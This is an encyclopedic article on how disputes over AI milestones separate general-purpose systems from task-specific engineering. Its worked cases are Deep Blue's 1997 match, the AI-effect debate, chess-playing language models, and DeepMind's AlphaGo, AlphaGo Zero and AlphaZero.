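# General-purpose systems and task-specific engineering in disputes over AI milestones

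## What counts as a general system and what counts as task-specific engineering

A milestone in artificial intelligence (AI) is a stated achievement that people treat, in advance or afterwards, as a marker of progress, such as a match won against a champion, a medal score in a mathematics contest, or a given level on a standard test. Researchers have set such targets since the 1950s, and machines have reached many of them. People then usually argue about whether the result counts. One side points to the result, while the other points to the months or years of work that people put into that one task and doubts that the machine has shown much beyond it.

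The argument keeps coming back because most AI milestones are valuable mainly as evidence. *AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 AI Snake Oil essay by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, contrasts artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the breadth of human ability, with the atomic bomb. The bomb was a good milestone for the Manhattan Project, they write, because nobody could doubt that it had exploded and it changed the world immediately. A machine's win at chess is just as easy to see, but it changes almost nothing by itself. People cared about it because they took good chess as a sign of thinking, and a sign's value depends on what produced it. So how a machine reached a milestone can matter more than the fact that it did.

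Task-specific engineering, or bespoke work, is any human work aimed at one task. A general system is one that nobody built for the task in question. This distinction is hard to apply in practice.

### Some terms from machine learning

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight, and training adjusts the weights over many examples until the program makes fewer mistakes. Nobody writes the rules that the network ends up following. A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text, using an enormous and varied collection of it. They usually then train the model further to follow instructions and reason in steps.

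Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on data chosen for a particular purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of a general model that engineers train on a large set of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the training strengthens whatever led to a good score. Developers use it for mathematics and programming, among other things, because a computer can check the answers. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems.

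### Where the engineering gets in

The oldest way to prepare a machine for one task is to write knowledge into it by hand. The knowledge can be rules, features (aspects of the input that the programmer thinks are worth looking at), or an evaluation function, which is a formula that scores a chess position, for example, by counting pieces and weighing the king's safety. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, remarked that it was really the research team behind Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine, that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, with the help of a powerful computer. In the crudest version of hand-coding, called the "big switch", the program recognises which test problem it is facing and looks up the answer its programmers stored.

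With systems that learn, much of this work happens in training. A team can collect millions of examples of the one task, fine-tune an existing model on them, or design rewards around that task alone. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objects that unlimited built-in knowledge or training data lets experimenters reach any level of skill, so the score hides how well the system copes with anything new. The extreme case is contamination, where a model has trained on the test questions themselves. A language model that has read thousands of annotated chess games from the web is harder to classify. Nobody chose that material to teach it chess, so it is not task-specific engineering. It is still preparation, though, and Chollet counts knowledge from such broad early training among the things that make benchmarks easy to game.

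The distinction also applies to what happens while a trained system works on a problem. The system may search through thousands of possible continuations. Its operators may have a language model answer the same question a hundred times, then choose among the answers by vote or with a checking program. The model also usually runs inside a harness, or scaffold, which is software that controls what the model sees, what it can remember and which tools it can use. None of this is task-specific in itself. A web browser and a notepad are useful for almost any task, whereas a harness that supplies a map of one video game is useful only for that game. Kapoor and Narayanan give an example of how odd the classification can get. Language models were at best mediocre chess players when they wrote, but an agent with internet access, told to play chess, could download a chess engine and play better than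 any human. The agent would still rely on engineering specific to chess, which other people had done years earlier and for other reasons.

People can also help a system through the conditions of the test. They may translate the problem into a notation the system handles well, give it more time than human contestants get, or run it on hardware that nobody else has. In BotPrize, a contest for programs that play a shooting game in a humanlike way, entrants received a description of the scene as text, so they did not have to interpret the screen image, as Hernández-Orallo pointed out. A chip that generates chess moves is task-specific, but a chip designed for neural networks speeds up any neural network, whatever its task.

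The boundaries between these ingredients are fuzzy, and outsiders often cannot see how much of each went into a result. In *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*, Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018) listed the resources behind an AI result, including data, expert knowledge, software, hardware, human effort and computation. They then checked which of these were reported in the papers on twenty systems that play Atari video games. Nearly every paper gave its scores in full, but none described the hardware. Reporting has not obviously improved since. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop most of the leading models.

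### Three meanings of "general"

Sometimes the general thing is the method. A team takes one learning recipe, applies it to chess and then to another game, and ends up with a separate trained system for each. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues offer a way to say how general such a method is. Let $C$ be the cost of creating it and $C^j$ the extra cost of adapting it to application $j$. Over $n$ applications the total is

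$$C + \sum_{j=1}^{n} C^j,$$

and as $n$ grows, the average cost per application approaches the average cost of adaptation. A method that took 1,000 days to invent and takes 5 days to move to each new game comes to 15 days a game over a hundred games. If each move took 500 days, it would hardly deserve the name. On this account generality is a matter of degree, and people can in principle measure it.

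*Does it appear "building in how we think" works*, a chapter of the 2021 report of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), describes a well-known exchange about methods. The reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton had written in 2019 that general methods which exploit computing power win in the end, and that championship-level chess and Go programs contain no strategies specific to those games. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that all of AI's notable successes had needed a great deal of human ingenuity. Both can be right, because choosing a good method for a problem takes ingenuity but is different from programming in strategies for a particular game.

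In a second meaning, a general system is one trained model that does many tasks without retraining. Most people now mean this when they call a language model general, but even specialists use the term loosely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines general-purpose AI by the variety of tasks a system can perform, yet it includes models that predict the structure of proteins and other biological molecules because people can adapt them to related problems. That adaptability is closer to the generality of a method. There is also the question of how many tasks make a model general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, avoid a yes-or-no answer by grading breadth in five levels, the highest being a system that can do everything the human mind can.

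In the most demanding sense, a general system is one that learns an unfamiliar task without help from its builders. John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, saw this as the aim of AI as a whole. In Hernández-Orallo's paraphrase, he wanted machines that do tasks "they have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand". A classifier that correctly labels new photographs of cats and dogs doesn't meet this standard, because its developer knew what the photographs would show and could prepare it for them. Chollet therefore separates ordinary generalization from what he calls developer-aware generalization, the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has encountered. His own measure of intelligence, the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, depends on this distinction. He is also unimpressed by benchmarks that simply gather many tasks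 together, because developers who know the tasks in advance can prepare for each one.

The ability to learn new tasks and the range of tasks a system can perform are different kinds of generality, not degrees on a single scale. A program that reads the rules of an unfamiliar board game at the start of a match and plays it decently is a general learner within board games, but it cannot summarise a newspaper. A language model may do hundreds of tasks without retraining but have plenty of examples of each in its training data.

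### An invented crossword solver

Suppose a written milestone requires a computer program to take first place in a national crossword tournament under the normal scoring. A team fine-tunes a publicly available language model on two million old clues and their answers. It then adds a search program that collects fifty candidate answers for each clue and looks for a combination in which the crossing letters agree. At the tournament, a volunteer types the printed puzzle into a file, and the system wins.

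Ana calls the crossword system general because nobody wrote in any facts about rivers or opera. The language model that the team started from can also draft a letter or repair a program, and the team could repeat the process for Danish puzzles in a month. Ben calls the system bespoke because the clues, the search for agreeing letters and the typed grid exist only for crosswords, and without them the same model finishes fortieth. If the organisers required every across answer to be entered backwards, the team would have to rewrite the search before the system could fill a grid. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) characterises narrow AI by this need for human repair after a small change.

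Everything Ana and Ben say about the system is true, and no further fact about it would settle their disagreement. Ana is talking about the method and the model before the team altered it, while Ben is talking about the system that entered the tournament and whether it can learn a new task by itself. If the unaltered model, given a photograph of the puzzle and a paragraph of instructions, did finish fortieth, it would meet no milestone. But that result may well be more informative than the altered system's about what such models will do next in other fields.

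Dr. Fill, the program that came top of the 2021 American Crossword Puzzle Tournament, combined generic neural networks, older AI techniques and some knowledge specific to crosswords. According to AI100, it made more mistakes than the human champions but came out ahead on speed.

### Meeting a milestone and what that is evidence for

Whether a system met a milestone as written depends on the rules and the record, but meeting it may show very little about the system's other abilities. In 2014 Kevin Warwick of the University of Reading organised a version of the Turing test, in which judges converse by keyboard and try to tell a computer from a person. A program would pass if judges took it for a human more than 30% of the time in five-minute conversations. A chatbot named Eugene convinced ten of the 30 judges, or 33%, and would have failed with nine. Warwick announced a milestone that would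 go down in history. Hernández-Orallo called the publicity preposterous, because the results were not significantly different from those of earlier contests, or even from what the simple chatbot ELIZA had managed fifty years before.

Chollet argues that it is fairly safe to infer wider ability from a person's skill at chess. No one is born knowing the game, so a strong human player must have learned it through a general ability that would have worked on other things too. A machine's skill may instead come from the learning ability of its programmers. Chollet uses this distinction to answer defenders of AI who complain that critics keep moving the goalposts. The writer Pamela McCorduck observed that critics greet each success with a chorus of "that's not thinking". In Chollet's view, the complaint confuses a chess program with the intelligence of the researchers who created it.

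Defenders fairly reply that every machine has builders, so a critic who discounts a result for any human contribution could discount every result. The judgment should depend on how much of the work served only that task, and whether the same people would have to do it again for the next one.

Sometimes nobody needs to infer wider ability from success on a task. Chollet grants that performance on a task is the right measure when the task is the goal, and a hospital that buys software to find tumours does not need it to play chess. But *Just aware enough* (2026) points out that many specialised systems work in surroundings that change, so success on isolated tests may not be enough to show how they will cope in use.

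*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes how researchers tend to credit a language model that does well on a mathematics benchmark with a general ability for mathematical reasoning. There is some statistical support for reading scores this broadly. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that Ilić and Gignac (2024) compared 591 models on twelve tests and found an average correlation between tests of 0.73, so a model that does well on one test probably does well on the others. But they measured this correlation across a population of language models, and it should be weaker for a system that a team has prepared for a single test. Giving a system two million crossword clues will raise its crossword score but need not change its other scores.

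A correlation between tests also doesn't show that each one measures the ability it is named for. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks, according to the same paper, and found that only 53.4% came with any evidence on that point. One standard check is to compare a new benchmark with an older one for the same ability, but *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) points out that few if any of the older benchmarks have passed such a check themselves.

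## Chess: Deep Blue and the 1997 match

### What people expected of a chess machine

People regarded chess as a test of thinking before any computer could play it. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, wrote the first article on programming a computer for the game, *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950). He thought chess was a good place to start because its rules and goal are exact, the problem is neither trivial nor hopeless, the board suits a digital machine, and people generally believe that skilful play takes thinking. He wrote that a solution would force us either to admit that machines can think or "to further restrict our concept of 'thinking'". He also hoped that it would lead to progress on more important problems, such as designing circuits, translating languages and making logical deductions.

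Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, expected even more. In *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence*, the historian Nathan Ensmenger (2011) quotes his view that whoever devised a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". But in their 1958 paper on chess programs, Simon, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw wrote that the machine had to make good moves for the right reasons, and that the work was valuable only as an attempt to simulate human thought. Simon's famous 1957 prediction that a computer would be world champion within ten years did not include this condition.

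The fruit fly comparison in Ensmenger's title dates to 1965, when the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod justified spending expensive computer time on correspondence chess by calling chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence. Geneticists study fruit flies because they are simple and convenient, and because the findings apply to other organisms. If chess played the same role in AI, beating the champion mattered less than what researchers learned by working on the game.

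### How a program chooses a move

A chess program needs a way to score positions and a way to look ahead. Shannon offered a rough scoring formula as an illustration:

$$f = 200\,\Delta K + 9\,\Delta Q + 5\,\Delta R + 3\,(\Delta B + \Delta N) + \Delta P - \tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta D + \Delta S + \Delta I) + \tfrac{1}{10}\,\Delta M + \dots$$

Each $\Delta$ is White's count minus Black's. $K$, $Q$, $R$, $B$, $N$ and $P$ stand for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. $D$, $S$ and $I$ stand for doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which are weaknesses, and $M$ is the number of legal moves open to a side. If White has an extra knight, Black has two extra pawns, one of White's pawns is doubled, and White has 35 legal moves to Black's 30, the score is $3 - 2 - 0.5 + 0.5 = +1$, a small advantage for White.

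In Shannon's example, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, which makes nine positions to score. The lowest score Black can force is +1 after White's first option, −7 after the second and −6 after the third, so White should choose the first. This holds even if a careless reply to the second would lose Black a queen, because the program scores each option by Black's best reply. This procedure, called minimax, works backwards from the scored positions, taking the minimum where Black moves and the maximum where White does. A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning avoids much of the work. Once the program has scored the first option at +1 and found a reply to the second worth −7, it can skip the remaining replies to the second.

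A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand continuations. Shannon estimated about $10^{120}$ for a whole game. A program therefore has to stop searching at some point and rely on its scores for the positions it has reached, and it will miss any disaster one move further on. Shannon distinguished programs that examine every move to a fixed depth from programs that, like a strong human player, follow only the promising lines. He preferred the selective programs, but in the following decades the exhaustive ones won nearly all the computer tournaments.

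### What went into Deep Blue

Shannon had also wished for a special computer with a "chess organ" in place of the usual arithmetic unit, but he thought it would cost too much. IBM later paid for something very close to it, which Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, who built it there, describe in *Deep Blue* (2001). The 1997 version was a 30-processor IBM computer with 480 chess chips, each of which could generate moves, search and score positions in hardware. One processor searched the first few moves and passed the resulting positions to the others. They searched further and passed their positions to the chips, which searched the last four or five plies (a ply is a move by one side).

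Each Deep Blue chip examined 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, and the whole system averaged 126 million during the longer searches of the 1997 match. In three minutes it could search every line to a depth of about 12 plies, and it followed some lines much further. The program searched forcing sequences, in which one side has only one or two reasonable replies, more deeply. In test positions from the match, a small version of the machine reached an estimated 40 plies. The engineers chose this uneven search because strong players calculate far deeper than any uniform search can, and because the team hoped to play Garry Kasparov, whom they knew for his complex attacks.

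The scoring was much more elaborate than Shannon's. The chips recognised about 8,000 patterns, and the team gave each a value. A rook's score depended on whether an enemy pawn stood on the same file (column), what guarded or blocked the file, whether the rook's own side had a pawn there, and how close the file was to the centre. If a pawn in front of the rook could capture an enemy pawn, the rook got about half credit for an open file, since the file might soon open. Campbell and colleagues call this detail critically important in the second game of the 1997 match. The team set the large majority of the features and weights by hand. An automatic tool helped with the weights for the pawns that shelter the king, and showed that the hand-set values were systematically too low.

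Human chess knowledge also entered the machine more directly. Grandmaster Joel Benjamin, with help from three other grandmasters, wrote most of an opening book of about 4,000 positions, and the team had the computer check every one overnight. Once a game left the book, a summary of 700,000 grandmaster games biased the machine towards moves that strong players had chosen often, recently and with good results. Databases gave exact results for every endgame with five or fewer pieces. Before each game, the team picked an opening repertoire to suit the state of the match and could put last-minute corrections into a small override book.

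An earlier version of Deep Blue had lost to Kasparov 4–2 in February 1996. For the rematch, the team more than doubled the number of chips, from 216 to 480. The engineers thought the search was already good enough, so they spent most of the time between the matches redesigning the scoring, which grew from about 6,400 features to over 8,000. Some of the new features dealt with particular problems in the 1996 games and in practice games against Benjamin. "Brute force" therefore describes only part of how Deep Blue worked, and Campbell and colleagues do not credit the victory to any single factor.

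Deep Blue was not general in any of the three senses. The minimax method could be used for other board games, but the chips worked only for chess, and the team could not even add a new chess feature to a finished chip. The machine also did not learn during play. *Deep Blue and human intelligence*, a mailing-list post from May 1997, quotes Campbell as saying there was "no psychology at work" in Deep Blue.

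### The match

Kasparov and Deep Blue played six games in New York in May 1997, starting with two hours for the first 40 moves. Kasparov came to the match with a rating of 2820, his highest ever, and *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, an account of the rematch, records that most experts expected him to score at least four points out of six. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which the difference $d$ between two players predicts the stronger one's average score per game:

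$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}.$$

A lead of 200 points predicts about 76%, counting a draw as half a win.

Deep Blue's team was better able to prepare than Kasparov was. Benjamin and the engineers could study Kasparov's whole career, while IBM worked on the new machine in secret. A smaller version did tour and play exhibition games. IBM also refused to give Kasparov the logs of the machine's calculations during the match. However, none of the openings the team had prepared specially for Kasparov came up.

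Deep Blue won by 3.5 to 2.5. Kasparov resigned the last game after 19 moves, and IBM's team collected the Fredkin Prize, which had offered $100,000 since 1980 to the first program to beat a reigning world champion. The winner's purse was $700,000 and the loser's $400,000. IBM then dismantled the machine. The result was a clear milestone because Deep Blue met the prize's written condition, but it was weak evidence of the machine's strength. Six games against one opponent are too few for a rating, and Kasparov would have won the match if one of his losses had been a win.

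### Was it thinking?

Some of the best-known objections predate Deep Blue's 1997 victory. In February 1996, after Deep Blue had won the opening game of the first match but lost the match, the New York Times asked several scholars what the machine's play meant. The Spokesman-Review reprinted the article as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. The philosopher John Searle told the paper that chess is mathematically trivial, because both players can see everything and every position has an optimal move. Chess is hard for us, he argued, only because our minds cannot find that move. He considered a machine that finds it no more important than a pocket calculator that adds better than we do. He said that human intelligence requires consciousness, and that Deep Blue did not worry about its next move.

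The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter reacted differently. His book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) had treated chess as a creative activity comparable to composing music. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he told the Times. "Now, I realize it doesn't." He still regarded Kasparov as a deep thinker, but concluded that a machine can play chess well without thinking deeply, just as an aircraft can fly without flapping its wings. Hofstadter made the remark after a match that the machine lost, 15 months before the 1997 victory, though Ensmenger quotes it as a response to that victory.

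Simon disagreed with both. He granted that he had been wrong in 1957 to expect that a computer would reach the top level of chess more through selective judgement than through speed. But Deep Blue could both calculate and discard useless possibilities, and he was willing to call that thinking.

Drew McDermott, who taught AI at Yale, had told his students after the first match that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. Days after the second, in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue*, the long version of an article for the New York Times, McDermott (1997) agreed that the machine was unintelligent but rejected the usual reason, that it searched blindly through millions of sequences and understood nothing. He argued that any explanation of intelligence must break it down into small steps that are not themselves intelligent, and that a brain is also made of neurons doing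 simple things. Grandmasters do not notice themselves searching, but people are unaware of most of what their minds do. If a master's insight came from comparing the position with 10,000 remembered ones, that process would look just as blind when written out as a program.

McDermott thought Deep Blue's narrowness counted against it. It could win a game but could not recognise a chess piece, pick one up or talk about the game it had just won. He called it a "little bit" intelligent. Like Hofstadter, he compared machine thinking to flight, but he reached the opposite conclusion. He argued that denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane flies because its wings don't flap.

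Time's *How Hard Is Chess* credited Deep Blue's builders, arguing that the machine had no more of a mind than a flowerpot and that the match mainly showed that human beings are champion machine builders. This view is close to Chollet's later distinction between a program's skill and the intelligence of the people who made it.

John McCarthy (1997) objected on scientific grounds in *AI as Sport*, a book review for the journal *Science* that took up Kronrod's comparison of chess to the fruit fly. He wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their effort since 1910 on breeding racing flies. There would be some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies". He listed ideas that the pursuit of tournament victories had pushed aside. Early programs discarded unpromising moves, but programmers abandoned this about 1969 because examining every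 move worked better. A Soviet program recognised that a move was bad because a similar one had already failed in a parallel position. People divide a board into regions that they analyse partly separately, which programs never learned to do. McCarthy argued that if the board were 8 squares by 32, people would play almost as well as before, whereas programs built on the existing principles could no longer search deeply.

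### The AI effect

The AI effect is the tendency to stop regarding a feat as a sign of intelligence once a machine can perform it. The standard expression of the idea comes from the computer scientist Larry Tesler, who said that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Hofstadter printed a version of the remark in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, 17 years before he concluded that chess did not need thought. Deep Blue is the usual example of the effect, and its critics are accused of changing their standard for intelligence after a machine had met it.

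Whether someone has moved the goalposts depends on the standard they set earlier. Hofstadter did change his standard, and he admitted it. Searle did not, because he had never accepted that any computation amounted to thinking. The objection to brute force was also much older than the match. Shannon disliked exhaustive search in 1950, and Newell, Shaw and Simon asked in 1958 for good moves made for the right reasons. Simon later became more lenient, and in 1996 he accepted a machine that relied on far more calculation than he had once thought necessary. The Fredkin Prize, however, had no condition about method, so anyone who had taken it as a test of thinking and brought up the method only after a machine won could fairly be accused of moving the goalposts.

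The objection can also be treated as a forecast that little of Deep Blue would be useful elsewhere. According to the introduction to Seirawan, Simon and Munakata (1997), a set of commentaries in the Communications of the ACM, Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata instead expected powerful applications to follow. But the chips could only play chess, and the 8,000 patterns described only chess positions. The approach also failed at Go, where a position can offer up to 361 moves. When Ensmenger published in 2011, the best Go programs were still at the level of advanced amateurs.

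The forecast was largely right, but most of the critics had blamed the wrong part of the machine. Search transferred fairly well, and AlphaZero later combined it with a scoring function learned from self-play to reach superhuman strength at chess and other games. The hand-made chess knowledge could not be reused for other games, and people who spoke of brute force hardly mentioned it. McDermott's diagnosis of narrowness has held up better than the complaint about blind search. McCarthy was right that exhaustive search would not master Go, but the programs that did master it had no explicit procedure for dividing the board, which he had called absolutely necessary.

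### What chess did to AI research

Ensmenger argues that the choice of chess also changed what AI researchers worked on. He borrows the idea from historical work on the fruit fly, which suited studies of inheritance so well that geneticists neglected embryology. Chess similarly favoured minimax, an algorithm that was easy to program, tolerated mistakes in the code and played better on faster computers. A 1976 chess program fitted into 1,024 bytes of memory. By the end of the 1960s, minimax so dominated the competitions that researchers had effectively abandoned other approaches.

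Chess also came with a standard notation, centuries of recorded games, numerical ratings and a circuit of tournaments, so programmers could demonstrate progress every year while other branches of AI were missing their targets. After the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus mocked the weak chess programs of the 1960s, AI researchers arranged for him to play one, and he lost. They publicised the result widely, although Dreyfus had never claimed to be a good player and his criticism of AI did not depend on his skill at chess. Ensmenger judged that chess programs grew far stronger but produced little fundamental theory, and that "increasingly no one much cared".

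His account of why minimax won is convincing, but what the field lost as a result is harder to establish, because nobody can know what the same researchers would have discovered if they had spent those decades on Go or on something other than games. He also shows that visible progress in chess helped the field when funding fell in the 1970s. His claim that a minimax program needs little chess knowledge fits the small programs of the 1970s better than it fits Deep Blue. His claim that computer chess never had a second act became outdated six years later with AlphaZero.

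### How well language models play

Chess has since become a test of general language models, which, unlike Deep Blue, are not built to play it. Their strength at the game is partly a by-product of broad training. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) reviewed 13 papers on chess-playing language models and found that only five estimated a rating, and that no two used the same conditions. Ratings from different papers therefore cannot be compared with each other or with human players' ratings.

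Early results were mixed. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) cites a 2023 estimate of around 1750 for the chess rating of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The same paper reports training a language model on chess to a rating of about 2630, which is grandmaster level. *LLM CHESS* (December 2025) tested general models against a chess engine with adjustable strength and converted the results to chess.com ratings. Only OpenAI's o3, at its low reasoning setting, rated above the site's average of 611. Magnus Carlsen's rating there was 2839.

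The general models of 2026 are stronger. *Game Arena* (2026) had ten leading models play one another in February. The top two were versions of Google's Gemini 3, rated 1325 and 1297 on a scale internal to the contest. The models were about level in the opening, where they all favoured the Sicilian Defence, but the weaker ones steadily lost ground from the middle of the game. By November, *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) had reported on 39 models, with Gemini 4 Carbon at 1648, GPT-6 Astra at 1437 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 1315. These ratings measure only the distance from the weakest model in the table, which is set at zero. The gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6 Astra implies that Gemini would take about 77% of the points in a match.

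*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (October 2026) uses a scale closer to the one human players use, with ratings anchored to the website Lichess. Each model played 32 games against eight engines. The paper's winning chances imply ratings of about 2070 for OpenAI's Sol and 2200 for Google's Gemini, both with high reasoning effort. Queen, the authors' own chess-trained model, reached 2697.

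Queen shows how hard it is to say what kind of system is playing chess. It combines a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, with a small language model. The network reads the board, and the language model puts a move and the reasons for it into words. Novaknown (2026) reported in *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine Is Removed* that the network alone rates 2987. Without the network, the language model's rating falls to 514, and it lost all 32 of its games. Measurements of the full system's strength also vary by source, and *CHSM8* (2026) put it at 2354 over 200 games.

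A general model can also approach chess by writing an engine, much like the agent in Kapoor and Narayanan's example that downloads one. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate* (2026) studied engines that general coding agents had written from scratch in many programming languages. Tested against opponents of known strength, the engines had ratings from a few hundred points to about 2096 for the best one, which was written in Java. Another Java engine, from a separate session, reached only 1509. The agents are general in the sense that one trained model does many tasks, but the engines they wrote can only play chess.

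## Go: from AlphaGo to AlphaZero and MuZero

Deep Blue's kind of search did not work in Go, and nearly two decades after the 1997 match the best Go programs still played at amateur level. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) gives typical figures of about 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game, compared with 35 and 80 in chess. Go positions were also harder to evaluate. A chess program can roughly judge who is ahead by counting pieces, but nobody had found a comparable formula for Go.

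DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google, overcame both obstacles with AlphaGo. By 2019 it had rebuilt the program three times, each time leaving out something that engineers had previously supplied.

### AlphaGo: human games and a built-in search

DeepMind first trained AlphaGo's policy network, a neural network that gives every legal move a probability, to predict strong human players' moves in 30 million positions from an online Go server. On positions held back from training, it ranked the human's move first 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best result from other groups. The network then played against earlier versions of itself, and reinforcement learning made the moves that led to wins more likely. The improved version beat the original in more than 80% of their games.

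Finally, the engineers had the improved network play 30 million games against itself, took one position from each, and trained a second network, the value network, to predict the winner from the position alone. They had first tried this with the human games, but the network memorised the results instead of learning to judge positions. Training all the networks took about a month on 50 graphics processors (GPUs).

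The networks also received hand-made features, such as how many empty points adjoin a group of stones and whether a move would win a "ladder", a chase that can run across the whole board. With only the board and the recent moves as input, accuracy fell to 55.7%. Small gains in accuracy produced large gains in playing strength.

AlphaGo's lookahead, called Monte Carlo tree search, was an existing technique that the engineers programmed in. From the current position, the program follows one promising move after another until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. It estimates who is winning there and uses the estimate to update the average score of every move along the path. Then it starts again from the current position. When time runs out, it plays the move it has tried most often. At each step, it follows the move $a$ in position $s$ with the highest value of

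$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

$Q$ is the move's average score so far, $P$ is the policy network's probability for it, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $c$ is a constant. Suppose $c=1$ and the search has tried move A eight times and move B once. A has $Q=0.50$ and $P=0.6$, while B has $Q=0.45$ and $P=0.3$. The formula gives 0.70 for A and 0.90 for B, so the search tries B next. If that lowers B's average to 0.30, B's total falls to about 0.62 and the search returns to A. The search therefore tries good moves most often but still checks the others occasionally.

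AlphaGo scored a new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game, in which a crude move predictor played both sides. The predictor relied on small hand-specified patterns of stones.

AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015 it beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, running on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1. ChessBase, a chess news site, reports that AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0 in May 2017.

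Silver and colleagues contrasted AlphaGo with Deep Blue, whose evaluation function was handcrafted, and stressed that AlphaGo's networks learned through general-purpose methods. Their description of the learning is accurate, but AlphaGo also used features, patterns and human games that were specific to Go.

### AlphaGo Zero: learning from self-play

AlphaGo Zero, published in October 2017, used no human games, hand-made features or quick simulated games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a single network that takes in the stones on the board and the recent moves, and returns move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ and an estimate $v$ of who will win. The network starts with random weights, so its first games make no sense.

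The program plays against itself and runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations before each move. For every position it stores $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, the share of the search's visits that went to each move, and after the game it adds the result $z$, which is $+1$ for a win and $-1$ for a loss. Training then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

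The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner. The second penalises move probabilities that differ from those produced by the search, and the third discourages large weights. If the network gave a move 5% and the search spent 40% of its visits on it, training moves the 5% towards 40%. The search usually finds better moves than the network does alone, so copying it improves the network, and a better network makes the next search stronger. When a new version won more than 55% of its test games against the current best, it replaced that version in generating training games.

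After three days of training, in which it played 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. It ran on four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while its opponent used 48. No person could play 4.9 million games, and one survey of AI experts includes a separate milestone for learning Go from about as many games as a human plays.

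A larger AlphaGo Zero network trained for 40 days reached an Elo rating of 5,185, against 3,739 for the AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol. It also won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had the same algorithm and network design but was first trained on human games and used handcrafted features. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

DeepMind had also changed the network, so the 100–0 score cannot be put down to the removal of human knowledge alone. In a separate comparison, a design borrowed from image recognition added more than 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. In a fairer test, DeepMind trained a network of the new design on human games. This network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught program overtook it within 24 hours. In *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from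 humans* (2017), Axios quoted the computer scientist Satinder Singh, who concluded that reinforcement learning can do much better than relying on human expertise.

Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of Go that AlphaGo Zero still used. The search used the rules to work out the position after each move and to score finished games. The network's input was a 19-by-19 grid, and the program made use of the fact that the rules stay the same when the board is rotated or reflected. An automatic procedure also tuned the search settings for Go. Everything else, including the standard corner sequences that professionals study, came from self-play. Ladders are among the first things beginners learn, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

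### AlphaZero: one recipe for three games

In December 2017, Silver, Hubert and colleagues presented AlphaZero in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. They had removed the parts of AlphaGo Zero that suited only Go. AlphaZero allowed for draws, and it did not rotate or reflect the board because pawns move in only one direction. It used the same settings for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), except for the amount of random exploration, which the team scaled to the usual number of legal moves in each game.

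AlphaZero's engineers still supplied the rules and wrote a separate encoding of the board and moves for each game. The Go input has 17 grids of numbers, while the chess input has 119, including grids for castling rights and repeated positions. The engineers also trained a new network from scratch for each game, so although the method was general, the trained chess network could not play shogi.

AlphaZero overtook the chess engine Stockfish after four hours of training, during which 5,000 TPUs generated games. A single chip would have needed more than two years to do the same work. The complete chess run took nine hours and 44 million games. In 100-game matches, AlphaZero scored 28 wins and 72 draws against Stockfish, and 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses against the shogi champion program Elmo. In Go, it won 60 games to 40 against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. It examined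 about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so it came closer than Deep Blue to the selective search that Shannon had preferred in 1950.

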